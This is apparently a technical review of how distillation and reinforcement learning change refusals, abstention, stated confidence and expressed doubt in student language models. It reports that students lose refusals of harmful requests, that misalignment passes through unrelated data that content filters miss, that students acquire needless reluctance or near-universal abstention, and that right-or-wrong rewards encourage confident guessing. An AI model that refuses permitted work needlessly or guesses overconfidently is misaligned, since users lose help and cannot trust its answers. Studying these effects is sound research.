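An automatic judge classed 57% of o1-mini's responses as plain refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning safe but close to harmful material, such as a careful discussion of a controversial episode in history. In the borderline responses, o1-mini did more than decline, so a student that copies them gets practice in engaging with alarming prompts. The responses show where o1-mini stopped but not why. Some developers also train students on a teacher's safety reasoning, which might help.

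The second suspicion is that students magnify the teacher's occasional unsafe answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) found a similar effect in small image, audio and text models. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement often rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. This is only an analogy, because none of those models were assistants that refuse requests.

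Finally, narrow training may have overwritten what the students could already do. All three scored 5 to 8 points lower on school maths problems afterwards.

The last column of the table shows the results of training on only the plain refusals. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's deterioration shrank by more than half. Maths scores stayed about as low as with the full data, so any forgetting they reflect can't be the main reason the full data did more harm. The borderline responses seem the most likely cause. But keeping only plain refusals probably also removes most of the teacher's unsafe answers, and it leaves less data to train on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the borderline responses.

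The students trained on plain refusals may have become more likely to refuse without gaining better judgement. The researchers tested them on harmful requests and on maths, but not on harmless requests that look dangerous.

The requests in Swahili and Javanese tested the models out of distribution, since neither language was in the training data. After copying all the responses, Llama complied with slightly fewer harmful requests in these languages. Qwen gave fewer garbled replies but more unsafe ones, so it may have become more fluent without becoming more careful.

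Zhang and colleagues did not train any students with reinforcement learning (RL), so their results can't show that RL would have done better. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) came a little closer by training two students further on the same safety prompts, using either SFT or direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT raised compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 60% in one student and from 9% to 65% in the other. DPO lowered it to 7% and 0.5%, respectively.

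That is a huge difference, but SFT also cut the two students' accuracy on general exam questions by 13 and 26 points, while DPO barely changed it. This SFT run seems to have damaged the students' abilities in general, so it is a poor guide to what more careful imitation could do. Both methods used an existing safety dataset, so DPO's advantage here probably doesn't come from training on the student's own answers.

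### Refusals lost to harmless training data

A student can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its training data contains no harmful prompts. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small students on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The training loss weighted the reference answers and the token probabilities of a larger teacher from the same model family equally. On SORRY-Bench, a safety test, the Gemma student complied with 51% of harmful requests, up from 16% before distillation.

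Much of the increase depended on how the training text was formatted. Chat models normally receive text in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Compliance rose to 51% when the training text used this template but only to 19% when it left out the markers, even though every student was tested with the template.

Students trained without the markers also gained much less from the training. Gemma's score for matching reference answers on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 23.6 without the markers and to 30.2 with them. The plain format may therefore protect refusals largely because it leaves the student's chat behaviour as it was. Budathoki and colleagues doubt that weaker instruction-following fully explains the effect, since the less useful students were not always safer.

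The researchers also measured how differently the students responded internally to harmful and harmless prompts, which produce distinct internal activity in a chat model. For Gemma, the distance between the two fell from 369 to 176 after training with the template, but only to 356 after training without it. So the student trained with the template had partly lost the internal distinction that refusals seem to depend on, in addition to changing its wording.

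Most of this damage doesn't seem to require a teacher. Plain SFT on the reference answers, with the template, took Gemma to 53%, slightly above the distilled student. Qwen's figures were also about the same with either method. Llama is the exception. On a second safety test, HarmBench, its compliance rose from 12% to 40% with distillation and to 23% with SFT.

However, compliance rose only to 18% when the Gemma student trained with the template but its teacher received the text without it. A teacher can apparently preserve a student's refusals as well as weaken them, and it isn't clear why.

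### Abstentions and the "unknown" option

In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tries to separate the teacher's effect on abstention from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The study uses BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes in which every question has an "unknown" option. Half the questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger man outside a shop and ask which is bad with phones. The other half supply that information, so abstaining is wrong.

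Rath trained each student on about 52,000 prompts, once with a teacher's answers and once, as a control, with answers described as human-written. That description is doubtful because the control answers come from a cleaned-up version of the data used to train Alpaca, which Gudibande and colleagues list among the models fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. The control students may therefore have learned from a different teacher model.

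A model's output can be partly random, so it may abstain on a question once and answer it the next time. To measure this noise, Rath ran each student repeatedly before any training and counted how often an abstention turned into a stereotyped answer. The last two columns of the table give the loss beyond this noise, in percentage points, with a range where there were several training runs.

| Student | Abstained on unanswerable questions before training | Abstentions lost to noise | Further loss, control | Further loss, distilled |
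|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

The evidence is clearest for Gemma and Phi, which abstained often and consistently before training. Both lost abstentions under either kind of training, and lost more under distillation. For Gemma, the difference was 1.6 to 2.8 points in each of three pairs of runs. If answers that go against the stereotype also count as losses, the distilled Gemma students lost 10% to 15% of their abstentions and the controls lost 6% to 10%.

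SmolLM2 rarely abstained before training. Distillation left its few abstentions about as unstable as before, while the control made them somewhat more stable. OLMo's abstentions were so erratic that there was little consistent behavior to preserve. Without the noise measurement, a tester might have blamed training for the loss of abstentions that OLMo loses even without training.

The training answers contained almost no abstentions. Rath added some by mixing in multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was the letter of the "unknown" option. These questions made up 1% to 7% of SmolLM2's training data. The student then chose "unknown" on nearly every BBQ question, whether or not it was answerable.

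The habit spread to other subjects. On school science questions with "Cannot be determined" added as a fifth option, which was never correct, the student trained with the most added examples chose it 95% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model and 4% for a student trained by plain distillation from a Mistral teacher. Without the extra option, the first student answered as accurately as the original model, so it had kept its knowledge but learned to abstain almost every time that option was offered.

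By the definitions used here, that is a surface form of caution, even though no cautious wording is involved.

Rath paired each unanswerable question with an answerable counterpart and its correct answer, but a student trained on these pairs with SFT still took the extra option on 36% of the science questions. When the rest of the training data came from a teacher, the figure was 99%, although that student had also lost much of its accuracy.

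DPO can also produce this habit. A student trained with DPO to prefer the "unknown" letter took the extra option on 87% of a harder set of science questions, up from 7% for the original model. The format of the examples seems to matter more than the loss. When the added examples were in a mixture of formats, the student took the option only 5% of the time, but the examples did nothing to preserve its abstentions on BBQ. By contrast, SFT taught selective abstention in experiments by Kang and colleagues, who put "I don't know" labels on the questions that the student itself tended to get wrong.

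Another test suggests caution about multiple-choice results in general. Rath asked the distilled SmolLM2 students the BBQ questions again without answer options. The students were no more likely to give a stereotyped answer to the questions on which they had stopped abstaining than to the others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far imitation looks shallow, passing on a tone or a preference for one option. Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, suggest that it can also go deeper. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

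1. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of these responses.
4. The researcher asks this student for its favourite animal, and it names the cat more often than before.

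Misalignment, a tendency to behave harmfully, can also pass from teacher to student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes other experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

The training text never mentioned cats, so the student can't have copied wording about them. It must have learned something of the disposition behind the text, not just its surface form.

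*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises. An instruction such as "You love cats" has roughly the same effect on a model as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's text learns a vector pointing in a similar direction, and so acquires the preference for cats. If so, this would explain why teacher and student usually need to share a base model, since a different network would probably use that direction for something else.

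*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also raises a doubt about what the student acquires. If the teacher loves owls and the student names owls, the student may have picked up the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. For caution, the equivalent of learning only the concept would be a student that talks about risk more often but is no more careful.

The meaning of the training text seems to have little effect on whether a student picks up a teacher's trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary sentences named the teacher's favourite animal more often, with a 19-point increase for dolphins. The increase was 18 points when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. Filtering the text for content would therefore miss the trait.

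However, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a standing instruction that identified it as Qwen, the model's usual name. The student then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9% before training, but in only 13% when the instruction was removed, so the preference depended largely on that one line of text. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

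Misalignment seems to spread more widely than animal preferences, although Askin and colleagues also used LoRA. They trained teachers to misbehave in one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice, and tested the students on other combinations. Misalignment carried over better to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. If this pattern holds, a student whose teacher gave bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical texts.

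Subliminal learning can also happen without imitation. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that traits can pass through a judge model's scores during RL.

### Whether caution passes the same way

Most of the evidence on caution is about models losing it. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers and trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The students then refused less than before. In one model family, this loss grew steadily as the teacher's refusals weakened. In the other, it appeared only once the teacher refused almost nothing. The researchers did not try strengthening a teacher's refusals.

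*Mechanist* (2026) reports a similar result for laboratory safety. A student trained only on an unsafe teacher's safe answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of the test questions, compared with 20.3% before training. The figure was 18.3% with an ordinary teacher.

Training on a teacher's outputs can also make a student less cautious as a side effect. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Qwen originally declined to answer 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician. It declined less often after training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured one politician.

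There is less evidence that students gain caution. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore good behaviour in a misaligned student. But that student came from a model that had previously behaved well, so it may only have been recovering an old disposition.

Tang and Yen came closest to testing this directly. They used the same 22 scenarios to train one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to avoid harm and another to accept it. Both copies and the original model then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers and trained smaller students on them, including some from other model families. They then gave the students management scenarios in which reaching a goal would put people at risk. The table shows how often two of the students chose to avoid the harm.

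| Teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student | Granite 4.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 31% | 28% |
| Original | 46% | 45% |
| Harm-avoiding | 59% | 52% |

The students' choices moved toward the teacher's, even though the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals. This happened across model families, which is unusual. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but can also occur between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics.

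Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to places where the two modified teachers would have written different next tokens. These tokens made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "hold" or "spread". Leaving them out of the loss closed 64% of the gap between the two Granite students and 28% of the gap between the two Qwen students, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

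The caution the students learned was imprecise and did not generalize. In a second set of scenarios, only property was at risk and the sensible choice was to go ahead. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher went ahead less often than they had before training, so part of what they learned was a reluctance to act. Their refusals of openly harmful requests did not change consistently. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and the three Granite students barely differed.

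None of these experiments measured hedging, calibration, or abstention on questions the student can't answer. Harm avoidance is easier to pass on in one respect, because the right choice in those scenarios is the same for every model. A teacher's text might make a student more inclined to abstain in general, but it contains no information about which facts that student lacks. A proper test would need a teacher that abstains well, training text on unrelated subjects, and questions on topics where the teacher's knowledge differs from the student's.

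## Distillation on the student's own answers

Most of the distilled students described so far trained on text that a teacher had written. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text instead. A round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. It writes nothing itself, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
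3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to shrink the difference.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student's probabilities, $q$ for the teacher's and $V$ for the vocabulary, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a \in V} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(a \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

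The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities at every position, and it grows when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. Suppose that at the first word the student assigns 80% probability to answering and 20% to abstaining, while the teacher assigns 30% and 70%. The divergence at that word is 0.53, and training moves the student towards abstaining.

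Forward KL swaps the two models' roles, weighting by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. According to a review by Robert and Qader (2026), *One Symptom, Three Levers*, forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL lets it settle on one of the teacher's high-probability options.

Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treats as arithmetic although the ice would have melted. The teacher penalises the words that begin the mistaken reasoning but not the final wrong number, because that number is predictable from the preceding text. An invented architect's name might also go unpenalised, since a name is predictable after "The library was designed by". Most of the pressure to abstain would then apply to the opening words, where the student began to answer.

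Reverse KL also gives a weaker training signal on tokens that the student is unlikely to produce. A student that almost never abstains therefore learns little about abstaining, as in reinforcement learning (RL). Thinking Machines generally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to bring the student's writing closer to the teacher's.

The method's main attraction is that it takes less computation than reinforcement learning. In results from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines cites, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, after 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours.

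### What on-policy training fixes and what it leaves

On-policy distillation removes exposure bias because the student gets feedback on text it writes itself, including its mistakes. The imitation gap remains, because the teacher may still know things the student doesn't.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees privileged context, such as a worked solution or an error message from a failed attempt. Developers use it because it doesn't require a larger model. Teacher and student learned the same facts in pretraining, so the teacher's only advantage is the extra context. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "privilege illusion" for mistaking this kind of advantage for a skill the student could learn. When they gave hints to a larger teacher but not to its student, the student improved slightly and then got worse.

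Reverse KL does change what a student does when it lacks the teacher's information. SFT teaches it the average of the teacher's possible responses. Reverse KL teaches it a geometric mean instead, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_h\left[\log q_h(a)\right]\right),$$

where $h$ is the information that only the teacher has. This gives little weight to any response that the teacher would reject for even one value of $h$.

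Suppose two architects are equally likely to have designed the library, and a teacher that has the correct answer gives the right name 90% of the time, the wrong name 1% and "I don't know" 9%. The SFT student names each architect 45.5% of the time and abstains 9%, while the reverse-KL student names each 34% of the time and abstains 32%.

So reverse KL can favour abstention only if the teacher gives it enough probability. If the teacher gives "I don't know" 0.1% and the wrong name still gets 1%, the reverse-KL student abstains 0.5% of the time. A teacher that has just read the answer has little reason to abstain, so self-distillation is likely to resemble this second case.

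### Stated confidence

*The Illusion of Certainty* applies this reasoning to models that end each answer by stating the probability that it is right. It sets out three propositions about a teacher with privileged context.

**The student can't work out how likely the teacher is to succeed.** Suppose a student solves a problem half the time. The teacher solves it 90% of the time with a good hint and 10% of the time with a misleading one. The student can't tell from the problem which hint the teacher saw. If both hints are equally common, the student's best estimate of the teacher's chances is 50%, which is also its own success rate.

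**The teacher's reasoning is less varied than the student's.** Useful context rules out some lines of reasoning for the teacher, so its probabilities are more concentrated on average. Training the student to match them penalises it for uncertainty it ought to have.

**The teacher's confidence is too high for the student.** Developers supply correct solutions and good demonstrations as hints rather than choosing hints at random, so the teacher nearly always has the 90% hint. The student then learns to state 90% confidence on a problem that it solves half the time.

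The proof of the second proposition covers only the teacher. The effect on the student also depends on the loss. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) finds that with forward KL, a teacher given the answer can spread the student's probabilities too widely instead of narrowing them.

*The Illusion of Certainty* tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on science questions and tasks that involve calling software tools. The table gives the science results for Qwen3-8B. One form of self-distillation showed the teacher a demonstration and the other showed it feedback. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

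| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.587 |
| Demonstrations | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.486 |
| Demonstrations, with the repair | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| Feedback | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 | 0.157 |
| Feedback, with the repair | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 | 0.141 |

The paper's text says that self-distillation widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its figures show that the gap narrowed. In all eight comparisons of a self-distilled student with its starting model, confidence rose but accuracy rose more. The gap sometimes barely shrank, as on tool use, where Qwen's went from 32.4 points to 32.0 with demonstrations.

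That student's average confidence was 99.6%, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The share of pairs in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one fell from 39.6% before training to 8.5% afterwards. However, this measure improved in six of the eight comparisons.

Privileged context also can't be the only cause of the overconfidence. The researchers trained other students with ordinary RL, which rewarded correct answers and involved no teacher. These students had worse ECE than the students distilled from feedback in three of four comparisons, though two of the three differences were small.

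The repair replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each question several times, and a program checks the answers. If the student gets three out of eight right, the program writes 0.375 in place of the confidence statement, both in the student's answer and in the context the teacher sees. Distillation then proceeds as usual.

This is the same idea as building "I don't know" labels from a student's own failures, applied to probabilities. It cut ECE in every comparison and left accuracy about the same or higher, without an RL-style calibration reward. It can overshoot, as the science student trained on demonstrations did by 11.8 points. It also needs at least about eight attempts per question. With fewer, the measured success rates were too coarse and the student stayed overconfident.

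Some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. After training on tool use alone, the repaired Qwen student had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 without the repair, though 0.358 is still a large error.

### Doubt in the middle of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, with remarks such as "Wait, is that right?" Self-distillation can remove these too. At the start of training, teacher and student are the same network, so only the privileged context $z$ can make them score a token differently. As Robert and Qader explain, the training signal for token $y_t$ is then

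$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If "maybe" has a probability of 10% without the solution and 1% with it, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the word rarer.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this effect of context is. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varying amounts of help on 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

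| What the model saw besides the problem | Right | Length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

A model that has read the full solution writes far less and expresses doubt less often in what it does write. That makes sense for a model that has the solution, but the student will have to answer without it.

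Kim and colleagues then trained this model on a broad set of maths problems and tested it on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary RL raised its score on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0% and slightly increased its use of doubt words. Self-distillation with the full solution cut the score by about 40%, or roughly 22 percentage points, and sharply reduced the doubt words. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop in score smaller. Updating the teacher along with the student made it larger, probably because as the student grew more confident, so did the teacher it was learning from.

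To test whether the missing doubt caused the drop in scores, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during RL, with no teacher involved. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. RL can therefore also lower scores if its reward discourages doubt.

In chemistry, the same form of self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from maths to the variety of the questions. The chemistry set had only six main types of question, and the test used the same types. The maths set had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems were new. When the researchers trained students on sets of 1 to 512 maths problems, those trained by self-distillation learned small sets quickly but did worse than those trained by RL on the largest. Self-distillation harmed performance on unfamiliar problems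 most when the training set was smallest. A student that has practised a procedure many times can manage without reconsidering its answers, so a test on familiar questions won't reveal that it has stopped doing so.

### Whether expressing doubt does any work

The same team ran a more controlled experiment that month, in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty or doubt, kept 800 correct answers from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers, which contained no outside solution. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

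| Model | Before | After | Fall in right answers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |

AIME scores are noisy. Robert and Qader note that one question changes the score by more than three points and that rerunning a model can shift it by as much as fifteen. The drops for the three Qwen models are small enough to be partly due to chance. The drops for the two DeepSeek models are harder to explain that way, and all five scores fell.

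This experiment had no comparison group trained on ordinary answers, but the self-distillation study did. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME score fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on 800 of its own correct answers with their expressions of doubt left in. It fell to 20.2% after training on 800 correct answers that the model had written while it could see the solution. Fine-tuning the model on its own text therefore does little damage by itself.

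The researchers also took wrong answers from two Qwen models, cut them off partway and inserted an expression of doubt, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", without indicating where the mistake was. When the model continued from there, about 15% of the answers came out right. Without the remark, almost none of the answers cut off 90% of the way through recovered.

Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that a model can act on its doubt only after writing the doubt down. That is too strong, since later steps can also use the network's internal activity at earlier positions. But writing down a doubt does make the model more likely to write a check next.

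The doubt is also a poor indicator of error. When four reasoning models questioned a step without having found an error, they were on a wrong track only 24% of the time on average. By the definitions used here, much of this doubt is surface form, but it can still be useful because an unnecessary check only adds some text. However, the inserted remarks appeared only in answers already known to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers they would have made wrong.

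He, Li and Chen (2026) think these words matter less. In *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, they measured how a teacher's score for each token changes when the teacher also sees a solution. The score for "maybe" shifted noticeably in 97% of cases, and the scores for digits in fewer than 10%. When the added context was an answer, the shifts usually went the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers therefore treat such words as surface wording and discount the part of the teacher's signal that context alone can explain. Their method kept 52% to 65% of the signal and outperformed standard on-policy distillation.

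The two views are compatible in practice. If the score for "maybe" changes because of the teacher's extra context rather than its knowledge, ignoring that change preserves the student's expressions of doubt, whether or not those expressions help.

Self-distillation doesn't always suppress doubt. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), doubt words became more common as self-distillation went on, and wrong answers contained more of them than right ones. The direction of the KL divergence may explain some of the disagreement, since the best-known version of the method uses forward KL and the version Kim and colleagues tested uses reverse KL.

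These experiments all concern doubt that helps a model reach an answer, and none measured whether the student told the user how unsure it was. A model could check its work thoroughly and then give a wrong answer with complete confidence, or barely check its work and still tell the user it is unsure.

### A student that abstains better than its teacher

On-policy distillation can improve abstention when the teacher has no hidden information. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Its method adds a second teacher, weaker than the student, as a bad example.

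At each position, the program looks for tokens where the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers. It makes a token more likely if the strong teacher favours it and less likely if the weak teacher does. With $q_s$ for the strong teacher and $q_w$ for the weak one, the loss is

$$-\sum_{a} m_a\, \pi_\theta(a) \tanh\left(\log \frac{q_s(a)}{q_w(a)}\right),$$

where $m_a$ is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for the rest. If the strong teacher gives the first word of an abstention 60%, the student 40% and the weak teacher 10%, the tanh term is 0.95 and training raises the student's probability.

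The table shows how often each model abstained correctly.

| | Qwen3 (1.7B student) | Llama 3.2 (3B student) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.7% | 46.2% |
| Weak teacher | 30.6% | 8.5% |
| Strong teacher | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Student, ordinary distillation with reverse KL | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| Student, ordinary distillation with forward KL | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Student, contrastive distillation | 71.6% | 73.0% |

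Both contrastive students beat their strong teachers. They also gave more exactly right responses over the whole test, so they weren't just abstaining on everything. About half of the test questions have an answer. The published scores imply that the Qwen student got about 73% of those right and its teacher about 74%, so the extra abstentions only slightly reduced the student's correct answers.

This was possible partly because the passage contains everything needed to decide whether to abstain. Both models can read it, so the right response is the same for both. Hou and colleagues also trained only on questions that the strong teacher got right at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never got right. The student therefore learned from the strong teacher on questions where that teacher was reasonably competent. Selecting these questions required an answer key, so the student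 benefited from more than the teachers' judgement. The student also practised this particular task, while its teacher was a general-purpose model.

The contrastive loss also helps because it gives the student's probabilities a direction to move in but no target to match. Ordinary distillation stops changing the student once its probabilities match the teacher's, whereas the contrastive loss can push the student past the strong teacher's 60%, because the program updates the student probabilities it uses to select tokens only once per pass through the data. But this can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary forward KL also took the Qwen student well past its teacher.

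Hou and colleagues tested abstention only on the dataset they trained on. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used self-distillation with reverse KL to test whether abstention transfers more widely. They gave the teacher an instruction as its privileged context, rather than an answer. The instruction was to answer if the question gives enough information and to abstain if it doesn't. They trained on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. Training took ten updates, each using 32 of the student's own attempts. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 744 other questions.

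| | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Right answers to answerable questions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Given the instruction at test time, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the same problem with the rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

Restoring the missing rate removed the benefit, so the student wasn't just learning from the wording of the problem or the extra training. The caution also carried over from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science, where correct abstentions nearly tripled to 72.5%. This caution is much closer to a disposition than the habit of choosing "unknown" that students in the previous section learned from fine-tuning.

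Before training, the student's reasoning already pointed out the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases it went on to make up an answer. Training cut that share to 4.5%. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. The instruction-following teacher therefore encouraged the student to act on doubts it already had, whereas a teacher that has read the solution discourages it from expressing doubt.

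The gain was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 53.5% to 64.1%. Longer training also increased needless abstentions on hard science questions, where a model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question. Li and Gu expect the method to fail when the model is confidently wrong, because its teacher would be just as wrong. For those cases, they suggest using a stronger teacher or having the model look up the facts.

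## How rewards make abstaining worthwhile

In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine how sure the student has to be before answering pays.

### The confidence needed to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $a$. If the student has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. This is more than $a$ when

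$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

With $a = 0$, the student should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising $a$ to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25%. At $a = 1$, even a nearly certain answer earns less on average than abstaining, and at $a = -1$, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

A developer can get the same thresholds by scoring abstentions 0 and changing the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero when

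$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the threshold $t$ that a developer wants and sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) The paper proposes stating the threshold in each test question. Without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for both a user who wants a guess and one who needs to avoid mistakes.

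What matters in general is where the reward for abstaining lies between the other two:

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

The rewards of 2, −3 and 0 in the trivia experiments by Kang and colleagues, for example, set a threshold of 60%.

The student doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training strengthens whichever response has scored better on similar questions. But something in its internal activity has to distinguish the questions it will probably get right from the others. Otherwise it can only treat them all alike, and if it is right 40% of the time and the threshold is 50%, its best policy is to abstain on everything.

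### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

RL for maths and coding commonly gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the threshold for answering is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Even a guess that is sure to be wrong scores no lower than abstaining.

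They are mainly concerned about tests, since developers compete on the results. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect of this scoring with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
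| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but the more cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1, the more cautious model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Even the more cautious model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because it got only 46% of the questions it attempted right.

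### The hallucination tax

If the argument is right, RL with a right-or-wrong reward will gradually remove any tendency to abstain that a model starts with. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer.

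After this training, the models abstained far less often on unanswerable questions (the paper's term is "refusal"). In some cases the rate fell by more than 80%. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from abstaining on 30% of unanswerable word problems to 8%.

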